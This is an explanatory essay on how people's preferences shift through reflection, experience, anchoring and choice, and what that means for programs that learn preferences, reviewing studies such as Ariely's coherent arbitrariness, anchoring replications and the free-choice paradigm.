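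The procedure also doesn't always find the nearest ranking. Suppose the user reports instead that the documentary is better than the arthouse film, and b over c is her weakest comparison. Dropping it gives c, d, a, b, which reverses four of the six pairs, although d, a, b, c would reverse only three. With ten films, if she reports that the last is better than the first and her weakest comparison is the one in the middle, the procedure swaps the top five with the bottom five. That reverses 25 of the 45 pairs, when reversing nine would have been enough. Whether this revision is small depends on whether one counts neighbouring comparisons dropped (one) or pairs reversed (25).

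A service that learns only "c over a" doesn't know how firmly the user holds each comparison, so it has to ask or guess. In Haret and Wallner's earlier paper, *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021), a user who holds the two old comparisons equally firmly gives up both, which leaves b unplaced. Neither paper tests this on people, who may not repair the circle at all when they notice it. Later experiments examine whether people repair it.

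### Reflection that goes further

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described a kind of revision that can go much further. A person reaches reflective equilibrium when she has adjusted her judgements about particular cases and her general principles until they agree. Someone who thinks large inheritances are fair, but is drawn to the principle that nobody should profit from the luck of birth, has to change either the judgement or the principle.

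Rawls distinguished two versions of reflective equilibrium, in a passage quoted in full by Mikhail (2011) in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*. In the narrow version, the person considers only principles that already more or less match her judgements, and reflection smooths out some irregularities. In the wide version, she considers every principle she might plausibly accept, along with the philosophical arguments for each, and her sense of justice then "may or may not undergo a radical shift". Rawls thought moral philosophy was concerned with the wide version.

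Part of the conflict with minimal change is only apparent. The streaming user reports one comparison, while someone who works through the wide version meets many arguments, and even a very cautious reviser might have to change a lot in response. The real disagreement is over whether a judgement deserves extra weight just because the person already holds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Catherine Elgin thinks it does, because otherwise a person could make her views coherent by ignoring whatever didn't fit. Michael DePaul gives initial judgements no priority, so a reader of Marx or Nietzsche may end up with a morality that has little connection to her old one. Both allow later judgements to override earlier ones, so they differ mainly over how strong the reasons must be.

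Rawls also thought a person is especially likely to revise a judgement if she finds an explanation that undermines her confidence in it and can accept the judgement that would replace it. That seems plausible to me from everyday experience, but Rawls offered no experiments.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun built a computer model of the process in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). A simulated agent accepts some sentences and holds a theory. It scores each combination by how well the theory accounts for the accepted sentences, how much the theory covers, and how faithful the accepted sentences are to those it started with. It then revises the sentences and the theory in turn until neither change raises the score. When revising the sentences, the agent may switch to any set, however different from the current one.

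In other versions of the model, the agent searches locally, changing its attitude to only one sentence at a time. In simulations with six to nine sentences and their negations, local searchers were on average less likely to finish at the highest-scoring combination, and they succeeded less often as the number of sentences grew. This is probably because some improvements require two changes at once, and neither change helps on its own. The learner that asked users to improve one part of a training plan at a time had the same difficulty.

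The weights can matter even more than the search. In versions where the score falls in a straight line with each departure, the best combinations are perfectly faithful to the starting commitments if faithfulness has more weight than the fit between theory and sentences; if fit has more weight, they achieve a perfect fit, however far they depart from those commitments. Two agents who give faithfulness only slightly different weights can therefore revise by very different amounts. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, found that the model increased agreement but didn't produce a unique result.

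### Transformative experience

Some large revisions begin with an experience instead of an argument. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it and also changes what she cares about most. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. A woman who ranks her career above family life may be unable to predict how she will rank them once she has a child.

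Minimal change doesn't help her predict this. Strohmaier and Messerli call these models "input-assimilation" models because they describe how a person should adjust the rest of her preferences once one or more have changed. The models don't limit the size of that first change. A new mother who finds that forty of her preferences have reversed could change the others as little as possible and still want very little of what she wanted a year ago. Knowing which preferences she used to hold most firmly may not help either, if the experience changed that too.

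One could reply that her basic preferences never changed and that she only learned what having a child is like. Strohmaier and Messerli accept that information explains some apparent changes in preference, but doubt that it explains all of them. For the reply to work in every case, one would have to assume that people have beliefs and preferences about an implausibly large number of finely described possibilities. Paul's argument is mainly about whether a person can rationally choose such an experience. It gives a reason to allow for jumps, but no estimate of how common they are.

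### Staying close to the present

If long reflection and new experiences can change a person so much, a program meant to learn her current preferences might do better to avoid both. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes something like this in *One-step hypothetical preferences*. An AI would estimate how a person would judge a situation after a short prompt, such as a friend's question or an email. The prompt must be the first of its kind within a short period, perhaps a week, so that the AI has little opportunity to change her values while learning them.

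The prompt may raise an issue that is new to her. Armstrong's example is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if somebody discovered a living tribe of them. He calls this a one-step hypothetical because it concerns what she would think on first meeting the problem, not what she would think if she were cleverer. The AI would estimate her answers to most of these questions without ever asking her.

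A reader of the proposal asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people into a choice they later stick to for consistency. Armstrong answered that it was a bit of both. He expects the answers to conflict sometimes, depending on phrasing and timing, and more often than answers to familiar questions do, but in a pattern the AI can learn from. He thinks the later rationalising matters less, since nobody would actually ask most of the questions. Another reader pointed out that someone may prefer an apple today and an orange tomorrow, which Armstrong treats as a preference that depends on circumstances.

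The proposal gives the most authority to first reactions, the judgements that Rawls's wide version leaves most open to revision. It also limits the size of the question but not the size of the change that follows from the answer. "Do you prefer the comedy to the arthouse film?" is about as small as a question can be, yet the answer overturned two of the three comparisons in the user's profile. And if she says yes to one phrasing and no to another, the service has to decide which answer to accept before it can look for the smallest change.

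## Valuations formed while answering

One explanation for why people's answers change with the phrasing is that they work out what they want from whatever the question brings to mind. This is called preference construction, and the best-known evidence for it comes from gambles. Suppose one gamble gives a 90% chance of winning $10 and another gives a 10% chance of winning $90. Many people choose the first if they can have either, yet name a higher price for the second. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern, called a preference reversal, in 1971. In their first experiment, 173 students chose between pairs of such gambles and later priced each gamble separately. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier gamble in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Noise alone would produce reversals in both directions, but the opposite reversal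 was much rarer.

One explanation is that people pricing a gamble start from the prize, which is also in dollars, and don't lower the figure enough to account for the odds. When they choose between gambles, they pay more attention to the chance of winning. A program that learned from these students' choices would rank the safer gamble first, while one that learned from their prices would rank it second, and it isn't obvious which would be wrong. In 1995 Slovic concluded more generally that stated preferences depend on the task and its context, because people form many of them while answering.

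Johnson, Häubl and Keinan proposed query theory in 2007 to explain how people form a valuation while answering. In their account, a person valuing a mug asks herself a series of questions, one at a time, such as what is good about owning it and what is bad. The first question gets the fullest answer, and that answer can make it harder to think of replies to the next. Sellers start with the reasons for keeping the mug and buyers with the reasons for not getting it, so sellers end up with a higher price.

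To test this, experimenters had people list their thoughts and scored the order from 1, if every reason for a higher value came first, to −1, if every such reason came last. Sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26, so both groups tended to begin with reasons for a higher value, but buyers less so. The price gap shrank or vanished when the experimenters told people to answer the questions in the other group's order, which is stronger evidence than the scores.

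### Tastes that people discover

The economist Charles Plott suggested instead in 1996 that people may have stable tastes but not know them yet, so their early choices are erratic and settle down with experience. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) gives the example of one of its authors, who was sure she disliked celeriac until she tried it.

They ran an online experiment to see what choices would look like if Plott were right. Each of the 646 participants spent a small budget each round on bread and ten imaginary fruits. A unit of bread was always worth 65 points, and points converted into money. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but participants saw only a guess, which could be wrong by up to 25 points in one condition and 49 in another. Buying one unit revealed the fruit's true value. Participants played either 10 or 20 rounds, with only some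 of the fruits on sale in each.

Participants contradicted their earlier choices less and less after the first five rounds, and by the end their behaviour looked settled. Of those who played 20 rounds, 86% tried no new fruit in the last three, although only half had tried every fruit and only 58% had tried every fruit worth more than bread. People discover that they overrated a fruit when they buy it, but they never discover that they underrated one if they avoid it. In round 20, participants underestimated the fruits they hadn't tried by about 15 points on average. Stable choices are therefore poor evidence that a person has found out what she likes.

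Delaney and colleagues assigned participants their tastes, so the experiment can't show that people really have existing tastes to discover. Participants also made clear mistakes in about a fifth of all choices, buying a fruit they had already tried when they knew that a better one was on sale.

Both views predict erratic early choices and orderly later ones, so that pattern can't show which is right. They differ on whether experience should remove the effect of an arbitrary starting point. If a person has a true value for something, trying it should move her answers towards that value wherever she began. If she made up the value while answering and afterwards only tries to be consistent, the starting point should keep affecting her answers.

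### An arbitrary number and six products

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, gave people starting prices plainly unrelated to value. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, two wines and a box of Belgian chocolates. For each product, the students wrote down whether they would buy it for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars, and then the highest price they would pay. A random draw decided which answer would determine any sale, so either could cost them real money.

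A number that affects a later judgement in this way is called an anchor. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. For the chocolates, the averages were $21 and $10. Across the six products, the top fifth offered between 2.2 and 3.5 times as much as the bottom fifth.

Each fifth had only 11 students, so these ratios are rough. The correlations between the digits and the prices ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, so the digits accounted for about 10% to 27% of the variation in price. Most of the variation between students had other sources, and some of it may well have come from differences in taste.

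The students' rankings were hardly affected. More than 95% put a higher price on the keyboard than on the trackball, and on the better wine than on the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, because the level of the prices is arbitrary but the differences between them make sense.

They explain it with a range of prices. Suppose a woman would pay something between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. She can easily refuse to pay $40 for the ordinary wine. At $25, which is inside the range, her tastes don't settle the matter, but she has to answer and says yes. That answer becomes a precedent. If the ordinary wine is worth at least $25 to her, the rare one must be worth more, and any prices she gives later have to be consistent with that.

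This account also predicts that people will respond much more to a difference when they can see it. According to Ariely and colleagues, Frederick and Fischhoff asked people to price small and large quantities of household goods such as toilet paper and tuna. The price difference was 2.5 times as large when each person priced both quantities as when each priced only one. Kahneman and Knetsch found that people would pay about as much to clean up one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean up all of them.

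### Prices for an unpleasant sound

Students might partly remember what a keyboard costs in a shop, so Ariely and colleagues next used a sound, which has no market price. They played a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones to 132 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Everyone therefore knew what they were about to price. The researchers then asked one group whether they would listen again if paid 10 cents and another whether they would if paid 50 cents. A third group got no such question.

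Next they named the smallest payment they would accept for hearing the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. They did this three times for each duration. After each answer, a computer drew a price at random. If the drawn price was higher than theirs, they heard the sound and received the drawn price. If it was lower, they didn't hear the sound and received no payment. Their answer didn't affect how much they received for hearing the sound, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

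On average, people who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents, those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40, and those with no anchor asked for 44. Within each group, people asked for more to hear longer sounds, so the prices from any single group would have looked sensible. The overall averages were 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 for 30 and 66 for 60, and the ratios between the prices for different lengths were about the same whatever the anchor.

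The gap between the groups also didn't narrow significantly over the nine trials, though prices fell somewhat in every group. This counts against discovery, since participants had several chances to hear the sound by the end. But it isn't decisive, because nine trials in 25 minutes is not much experience and the test could have missed a modest narrowing.

Another experiment used sounds ten times as long and social security numbers as anchors. People with numbers below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and those above it asked for $5.76. The more interesting result came from the order of the durations:

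| Order | First price | Second price | Third price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 100 seconds: $3.78 | 300 seconds: $5.56 | 600 seconds: $7.15 |
| Decreasing | 600 seconds: $5.16 | 300 seconds: $3.65 | 100 seconds: $2.01 |

The two groups' first prices were fairly close, although one group's first sound was six times as long as the other's. Each group then moved away from its own first price in regular steps of $1.50 to $1.80, so the same ten minutes of noise was priced at $5.16 if it came first and $7.15 if it came last. These steps are small compared with the $40 spread in keyboard prices, but not compared with the $2.21 difference between people with low and high numbers in this experiment. Consistency is the better established part of the pattern.

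Ariely and colleagues also ran auctions in groups of six to eight to see whether people would correct one another in a market. The three lowest bidders in each round heard the sound and were paid the fourth-lowest bid. Groups that started from an anchor of $1 kept bidding more than groups that started from 10 cents, and the average payments per sound were 59 cents and 8 cents respectively. The members of each group had all considered the same arbitrary number, and their bids converged towards that group's own level.

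The first anchor mattered more than later ones. In one experiment, 44 students priced three different sounds, considering an anchor price before each. Some were given anchors of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the others were given the same anchors in reverse order. For the first sound, students asked for an average of 34 cents after the 10-cent anchor and 73 cents after the 90-cent anchor. For the third sound, the students who had started with the 10-cent anchor still asked for less, 45 cents compared with 63, even though they had just considered 90 cents and the others had just considered 10. The gap was less than half what it had been for the first sound, so the later anchors may also have had some influence.

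### What the anchor moved

A higher price does not necessarily mean that the person dislikes the sound more. After the experiment with the long sounds, participants ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or finding that the milk has gone off. The anchor did not significantly affect the ranking. At the end of the experiment with three sounds, participants chose between the sound and having a finger squeezed in a vise, and again the anchors made no significant difference. With 44 people, that test could have detected only a large effect.

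Anchors probably affect more than money, which people may find hard to compare with noise. In a sixth experiment, 59 people at Berkeley tasted a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Half were asked whether they would rather drink a medium glass of it or hear the sound for one minute, and the other half were asked the same about three minutes. They all then made a series of choices between drinks and sounds of various lengths. On average, the one-minute group preferred the sound to the drink up to 82 seconds, and the three-minute group up to 162 seconds.

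So an anchor can move a trade-off between two experiences, at least when the anchor and the answer are on the same scale. The effect didn't noticeably carry over to comparisons on other scales. The same irrelevant number can therefore affect a rating, a price and a ranking of the same object quite differently, and a shift in one gives a learner weak evidence that the person's whole evaluation has changed.

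In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the same researchers ask whether people reliably know if a familiar activity is pleasant or unpleasant. They argue that if people don't, we can't assume voluntary trades make them better off.

### Weaker replications

The price differences in the original product experiment were unusually large. Bergman and colleagues repeated the experiment in Sweden in 2010 and found a significant effect for five of six products. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated it in 2012 and found no significant effect, and people with the highest anchors offered slightly less than people with the lowest.

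Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tested two possible reasons for the failure. The failed experiment had used random numbers instead of social security numbers, and had recruited people by email for a laboratory study instead of running the task in class. Yoon and colleagues varied both with 116 students, and neither made a significant difference. For the four products most like those in the original study, students in the top fifth by anchor offered 1.3 to 1.8 times as much as those in the bottom fifth. Across all items, each extra dollar in the anchor raised the price a student would pay by 19 cents on average.

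In a second experiment, it made no difference whether students thought they were in a class exercise or a study. In a third, each product had its own random number, and about half the students first recalled what they had paid for similar things. The effect was 26 cents per dollar, and recalling past purchases didn't significantly reduce it. This fits poorly with the discovery view, which suggests that memories of real purchases should protect people from the influence of a random number.

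Yoon and colleagues combined their results with the earlier ones. Over 30 items from five experiments, the average correlation between the anchor and the price was 0.27, so the anchor explained about 7% of the variation in price. They found no sign that selective publication had produced the effect. Anchors worked better when they covered prices people might really pay. Hardly anybody would pay even $25 for the chocolates in their first experiment, so anchors of $25 and $75 were both too high. For the keyboard, about two thirds of the students' prices fell between those two amounts. The failed replication had the least overlap between anchors and prices, but this explains only part of the difference in results.

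A much larger meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effects on many kinds of judgement. The average difference between judgements made after high and low anchors was large, at 0.825 standard deviations, and remained large after a correction for publication bias. But the effects were smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people were paid for accurate answers. The product experiment had both features, so one should expect a modest effect, which is roughly what Yoon and colleagues found.

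The evidence on the sounds is more disputed. Maniadis, Tufano and List, in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated one of the sound experiments and reported that the result failed to replicate. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. Both may have a point, since a small experiment can miss an effect without giving much reason to think the effect is zero.

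A random number therefore probably moves the prices people will pay, but by about a fifth or a quarter of the difference between anchors rather than by a factor of three. Yoon and Fong separately found that anchors still influenced people's valuations of goods eight weeks later.

### Criteria that change during grading

Something similar can happen to the standards a person uses, not just to the numbers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shreya Shankar and colleagues, 2024) studies people who check the output of language models. It presents a program that suggests criteria for good output, asks the user to grade some examples, and picks automatic checks that agree with the grades. Nine practitioners tried it. While grading, some wanted to add criteria because they had met a new kind of bad output, and some reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model tended to produce. The paper calls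 this criteria drift.

The user needs criteria to grade the outputs, but she finds out what her criteria are by grading. The study was small and qualitative, so we can't infer from it how many people change their criteria or by how much. Language models have also improved greatly since 2024, and graders now see different faults.

The two kinds of change fit different views. A user who sees an invented quotation for the first time and adds "no invented quotations" to her criteria has probably discovered something she cared about all along. Coactive critiquing, the method that lets a learner acquire new features, was designed for users like her. Another user might start by failing every summary longer than 100 words, notice after twenty summaries that nearly all of them run to 120, and decide that 120 is fine. Her standard now depends partly on what the model usually writes. If the summaries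 had run to 80 words, she might have kept the limit at 100 or even lowered it.

If a program pools all of her grades, it will learn a rule she never held at any one time. A simple check is to give her the first few summaries again at the end, mixed in with others. Some of the new grades will differ through noise alone, so the useful sign is a change in one direction, such as 120-word summaries that failed in the morning and pass in the afternoon.

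### A loop in which proposals move the preference

A program that learns from corrections shows a person a proposal before she gives any feedback. As an earlier section suggested, she may stop editing at something acceptable because the proposal anchors her, and her preference might then settle near where she stopped. The following illustration uses invented numbers to show what would happen if every proposal had this effect.

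A program drafts emails for a woman who would like them to have a formality of 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. Its first draft has a formality of 90. Reading any draft moves her preference 20% of the way towards that draft's level. She then corrects the draft, closing half of the remaining gap, and the program uses the corrected level for its next draft.

| Round | Draft | Her preference after reading it | Corrected draft |
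|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 42 | 66 |
| 2 | 66 | 46.8 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 56.4 | 48.7 | 52.6 |
| 4 | 52.6 | 49.5 | 51.0 |

The first draft, at 90, moves her preference from 30 to 42. She then lowers the draft by 24 points, which reduces the gap from 48 to 24, or 40% of the original 60. The gap shrinks to 40% of its size in every round, so her preference moves by 12, then 4.8, then 1.92, and so on, for a total of 12/(1 − 0.4) = 20. Her preference and the draft converge on 50, one third of the way from her original preference to the first draft.

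From its records, the program would appear to be learning well, because each correction goes in the same direction and is smaller than the one before, and soon she stops correcting altogether. If her utility falls evenly with distance, each correction closes half of the utility gap, which is good feedback by the standard of coactive learning. But the coactive learning guarantee doesn't cover her, because it assumes a fixed utility function. The program ends up almost exactly at her final preference but 20 points away from the one she started with, and the record of corrections wouldn't reveal this.

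If the first draft had been at 0, they would have met at 20. A researcher could detect the loop by giving similar users different first drafts and checking whether they end up wanting different things.

Slighter corrections make the problem worse. If each draft pulls her preference a fraction s of the way and each correction closes a fraction c of the remaining gap, her preference moves in total by

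s / (s + c − sc)

of the original distance. With s at 0.2, that is one third when c is 0.5. If she closes only a tenth of the gap each time, it is 71%, because she reads many more drafts that are far from what she wanted. If she rewrites the draft completely, she moves only 20%. A user who makes slight improvements is exactly the kind that coactive learning was meant to accommodate, but in this loop she is also the one whose preference moves furthest.

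A pull of 20% is in line with the 19 to 26 cents per dollar that Yoon and colleagues measured for a single anchor. It is much less certain that the pull would repeat in every round. In the experiment with three sounds, the first anchor had more effect than the later ones. If only the first draft pulled her, she would move to 42 and stay there. Drafts might also affect only how she edits, as the anchors affected prices but not the ranking of annoyances. She would then still want 30 but would have stopped saying so. The 20% is also an average, so it could mean that one user in five adopts the first draft's style completely while the other four ignore it. The program would then serve the four very well and never receive a correction from the fifth.

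Asking her how formal the email should be before showing her a draft removes the program's anchor, but she may then treat her own answer as the precedent. The people who priced the 100-second sound first came up with the $3.78 themselves, and they then asked $7.15 for ten minutes of it.

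## How making a choice changes later ratings

A choice might set a precedent much as a first price does, so that people like something more after choosing it over something else. Psychologists have tested this for more than half a century, mostly with the free-choice paradigm, which Brehm introduced in 1956.

### The free-choice experiment

A participant first rates a set of items, such as holiday destinations. The experimenter picks pairs that she rated the same or nearly the same, and asks her to choose one item from each pair. Finally, she rates all the items again. Typically, the chosen items have gone up and the rejected ones have gone down. This growth in the gap between them is the spreading of alternatives, and the spread for one pair is

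(second rating of chosen − second rating of rejected) − (first rating of chosen − first rating of rejected)

Suppose a woman gives Lisbon and Prague 6 out of 10 each and chooses Lisbon. She then gives Lisbon 7 and Prague 6, so the spread is (7 − 6) − (6 − 6) = 1. If she had started with Lisbon at 6 and Prague at 7, chosen Lisbon anyway, and ended with both at 7, the spread would also be 1.

According to Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, a person who chooses Lisbon over Prague is uncomfortable about Prague's good points and Lisbon's bad ones, and she relieves the discomfort by changing her opinion of both cities. According to Bem's self-perception theory, she observes that she chose Lisbon and infers that she must like it. Dissonance theory also predicts that her ratings of the two cities will move further apart after a hard choice than after an easy one, and experiments have usually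 found this.

### Spread without any change

Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the method could produce this result even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are noisy, so a participant may prefer one of two items she rated the same. Her choice gives a clue about which one she prefers, and she will probably rate that one higher next time.

Suppose each of the woman's ratings is equally likely to be one point too low, exactly right or one point too high, and that the true values of the destinations are spread evenly over the scale. A destination she rates 7 is then equally likely to be worth 6, 7 or 8 to her. Two destinations rated 7 have nine equally likely combinations of true values. The values are equal in three of these, one point apart in four, and two points apart in two. If she always chooses the better destination, her second ratings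 will put it ahead by (4 × 1 + 2 × 2)/9 = 0.89 points on average. Because the first ratings were tied, this whole gap counts as spread, even though her preferences never changed.

If she chooses the better destination only 80% of the time when the two differ, the spread falls to 0.53. It falls to zero if she chooses at random, because her choice then gives no information about her tastes.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated a free-choice experiment with ten artificial participants, 80 items and preferences that never changed. Over 10,000 repetitions, the ratings of the chosen and rejected items moved clearly apart after hard choices but hardly at all after easy ones. When both items were attractive, most of the change was a fall in the rejected item's rating. When both were unattractive, most of it was a rise in the chosen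 item's rating. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, since rejecting something good and accepting something bad should both be uncomfortable. Researchers therefore can't tell from this pattern whether dissonance or noise is responsible.

Another problem with Brehm's original analysis is that he left out the 21% of participants who chose the item they had rated lower. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) explain in *Preference Change through Choice* that this removed people whose preference for the chosen item was probably weak, so the remaining participants would show a larger gap anyway.

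### A mistake in the proof

Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that fixed preferences always produce a positive average spread, whatever the gap between the first ratings. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that the proof is wrong by describing a model that satisfies all the proof's assumptions but can produce a negative spread.

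For example, suppose Lisbon is worth 7 to the woman and Prague 6, with the same noise as before, and her first ratings happen to be 8 and 6. Her second ratings will average 7 and 6, so the gap shrinks on average from two points to one. The average spread is −1 if she chooses Lisbon and +1 if she chooses Prague. If she has a 90% chance of choosing Lisbon, the overall average is −0.8.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the method is flawed, because a sound method would show zero spread when preferences are fixed. But they argue that since noise doesn't always increase the spread, decades of positive results still suggest that choices affect preferences. This argument is only partly convincing, because they also prove that the spread is always positive when the first ratings are identical, and experimenters deliberately choose pairs with ratings as close as possible. It is more convincing for studies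 in which the ratings were a point or two apart.

### What survives the control

Chen and Risen proposed a control that doesn't depend on the proof. One group rates, chooses and rates again, while another rates twice and then chooses. In the second group, the choice can reveal preferences but can't have affected either rating, so any spread comes from noise. If the spread is 1.2 points in the first group and 0.89 in the second, choosing accounts for only 0.31 points.

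In Izuma and Murayama's first experiment, the two orders gave no significant difference. In their second, which made the choice more important to participants, the difference fell just short of significance. They combined these experiments with two others that had adequate controls and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of mostly uncontrolled studies. More than half of the traditional effect may therefore have been an artefact, though with only four studies the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.42. A later meta-analysis of artefact-free studies, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman's *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, concluded that choices do change preferences as well as reflect them.

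In one of the four studies, participants saw a reminder during the second rating of what they had done with each item, such as "you rejected it". The control condition had no such reminders because participants made their choice after the second rating. Salti, El Karoui and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, repeated the experiment with and without the reminders, using holiday destinations and an eight-point scale. The spread was larger than in the control condition by 0.64 points with reminders and by 0.25 points without them. Since the spread adds the changes in two items, 0.25 could mean that the chosen destination rose by an eighth of a point and the rejected one fell by an eighth.

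Even this small effect appeared only for choices that people remembered, and a second experiment with 36 participants had the same result. Salti and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't prove that people adjust their second ratings to match a choice they recall. Remembered pairs also had a larger spread in the control condition, where people gave their second ratings before choosing. Perhaps people paid more attention to some choices, which made those choices both easier to remember and better evidence of what they liked.

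Another way to remove the artefact is to make sure the choice reveals nothing about people's existing preferences. Sharot and colleagues told people that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen for two milliseconds and asked them to pick one. The screen showed nonsense, and a destination appeared afterwards as the one they had "chosen". People then rated that destination higher than before, but they didn't rate the "rejected" one lower. When a computer chose, the ratings didn't change.

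In *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, Holden (2013) asked participants specifically to compare the items, to make their answers easier to interpret, and found no evidence that choosing changed their preferences. On balance, though, choosing probably changes later ratings, but by a fraction of a point on the usual scales.

### How long the change lasts

The evidence on how long these changes last is much less consistent. Coppin, Delplanque and colleagues (2012), in *When Flexibility Is Stable*, review studies that seem to contradict one another. In one, the gap between ratings of chosen and rejected books lasted for the full half hour of the study. In another, ratings of jobs didn't change at first, shifted against the chosen job after four minutes, shifted in its favour after 15, and were back to normal after 90. In a third, people still liked a chosen art print more 11 days later, provided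 they had not had the option of exchanging it. But people who chose a small gift, such as a desk organiser, were less satisfied with it six to eight weeks later, and graduates' opinions of the employer they had chosen fell during their first year. In the last two cases, people also had experience with what they had chosen, so the declines may reflect that experience more than the effect of choosing.

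Coppin and colleagues had students smell and rate odours, choose between pairs of them, rate them again, and come back a week later. The spread was about as large after a week as it was immediately after the choice. In their second experiment, with 35 students, it also appeared for choices the students had forgotten. This seems to contradict Salti and colleagues, but neither odour experiment had the rate-rate-choose control, and noise can produce a spread whether or not anyone remembers the choice. Coppin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ran a third experiment in which the choice couldn't reflect existing preferences. They report a lasting effect there too.

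The longest test compared ratings made nearly three years apart. Its control is hard to interpret because it compares choices that participants in the main condition made on the first day with choices made three years later. Izuma and Murayama warn that one set of choices may have been noisier than the other, and the size of the artefact depends on that noise.

### A nudge along every attribute

These experiments measure ratings of the two items in the choice, but a choice could also affect how the person rates items they have never seen. In *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, Hornsby and Love (2020) model a person's preference as an ideal point in a space of attributes. For beer, the attributes might be taste and the colour of the label. Each attribute has a weight that represents how much attention the person pays to it. The closer an option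 is to the ideal point, the more likely the person is to choose it.

After each choice, the ideal point moves so that the same choice becomes more likely. With two options, the update for attribute j works out as

pⱼ ← pⱼ + ηγwⱼ(1 − P) × [(cⱼ − pⱼ)/d(c) − (rⱼ − pⱼ)/d(r)]

Here p is the ideal point, c is the chosen option and r is the rejected one. wⱼ is the weight on attribute j, and d is the weighted distance from the ideal point. P is the model's predicted probability of the choice, γ sets how strongly distance affects choice, and η is the learning rate. The model is called error-driven because the factor 1 − P makes a surprising choice move the ideal point more than an expected one. The expression in square brackets moves the point towards the chosen option and away from the rejected one.

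In Hornsby and Love's simulation, both types of option score about 0.2 on the first attribute, but one type scores about 0.8 on the second attribute and the other about 0.2. The ideal point starts at 0.5 on both attributes, each weight is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01. If γ is 1, the first choice of the 0.8 type moves the ideal point from 0.5 to 0.505 on the second attribute. On the first attribute, the ideal point stays at 0.5 because the pull toward the chosen option and the push away from the rejected one cancel out. So the model learns most about the attributes on which the two options differ.

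The simulated person had no reason to favour either type, but a few early choices happened to favour one. Those made similar choices more likely, and after 10,000 choices the person strongly preferred that type. Each step was tiny only because Hornsby and Love set a low learning rate to keep the simulation smooth, and a higher rate would give the same result in fewer choices. The model therefore doesn't predict how far a person moves after one choice, but it does show that steps too small to notice can add up to a strong preference that began by chance.

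Two large online experiments tested whether preferences spread to related attributes. In the first, 966 people each designed a toy robot and then met a rival robot built from all the features they had rejected. Both robots turned around to show random patterns on their backs. People tended to like the pattern found only on their own robot most, a pattern on both robots second, and the pattern found only on the rival least. The difference between the first two was very small. The rival also frowned, and participants learned that it didn't like their design, so some may simply have disliked the rival.

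In the second experiment, 953 Americans voted for one of two invented politicians who differed only on something trivial, such as liking cats or dogs. The politicians then revealed opposite views, assigned at random, on abortion, immigration or trade. Participants gave their own view on a scale from 1 to 100, where higher numbers were more right-wing. The median was 56 when the chosen politician held the right-wing view and 39 when he held the left-wing one.

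That 17-point difference makes the effect look larger than it was, because the answers were very spread out. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person whose candidate was right-wing would give the more right-wing answer only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the effect came from people who identified as Republicans, whose medians were 82 and 49.5. For Democrats, the medians were 40 and 31.5, and the difference was not quite significant. Hornsby and Love asked for each person's view only once, after the vote, so the results can't show whether many people moved slightly or a few changed sides.

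### Changing one's mind while choosing

Ratings may change before the choice, while the person is still deciding. Lee and Holyoak (2023) tested this in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice* with 178 people and 100 snacks. Everyone rated the snacks on a 100-point scale, chose one snack from each of 50 pairs, and rated the snacks again. In two of the three groups, people also rated both snacks in each pair when choosing between them.

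Between the moment of choosing and the final rating, the average spread fell from 4.0 to 2.1 points in one of those groups and from 6.5 to 2.2 in the other, a drop of about half and about two thirds. A program that asked someone to rate two drafts side by side would therefore get a bigger difference than if it asked about each draft separately a few minutes later.

Noise is unlikely to explain the average. Lee and Holyoak ruled it out with simulations, and the design is also less prone to the usual artefact because the pairs came from another group's ratings. Chance errors in participants' first ratings should therefore roughly cancel out across all 50 pairs.

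The same data give some idea of how often people reversed a ranking. In about 9% of all choices, people picked the snack they had first rated lower and then rated it above the other snack at the end. In about 6%, the final ratings disagreed with both the first ratings and the choice. If people's preferences never changed and both sets of ratings were equally noisy, these two figures should be the same. So perhaps 3% of choices involved a real reversal, and the rest of the 9% was noise. When the first ratings were within ten points of each other, the first figure was between 18% and 21% and the second between 10% and 13%. But that comparison is less reliable, because selecting pairs with close first ratings brings the artefact back.

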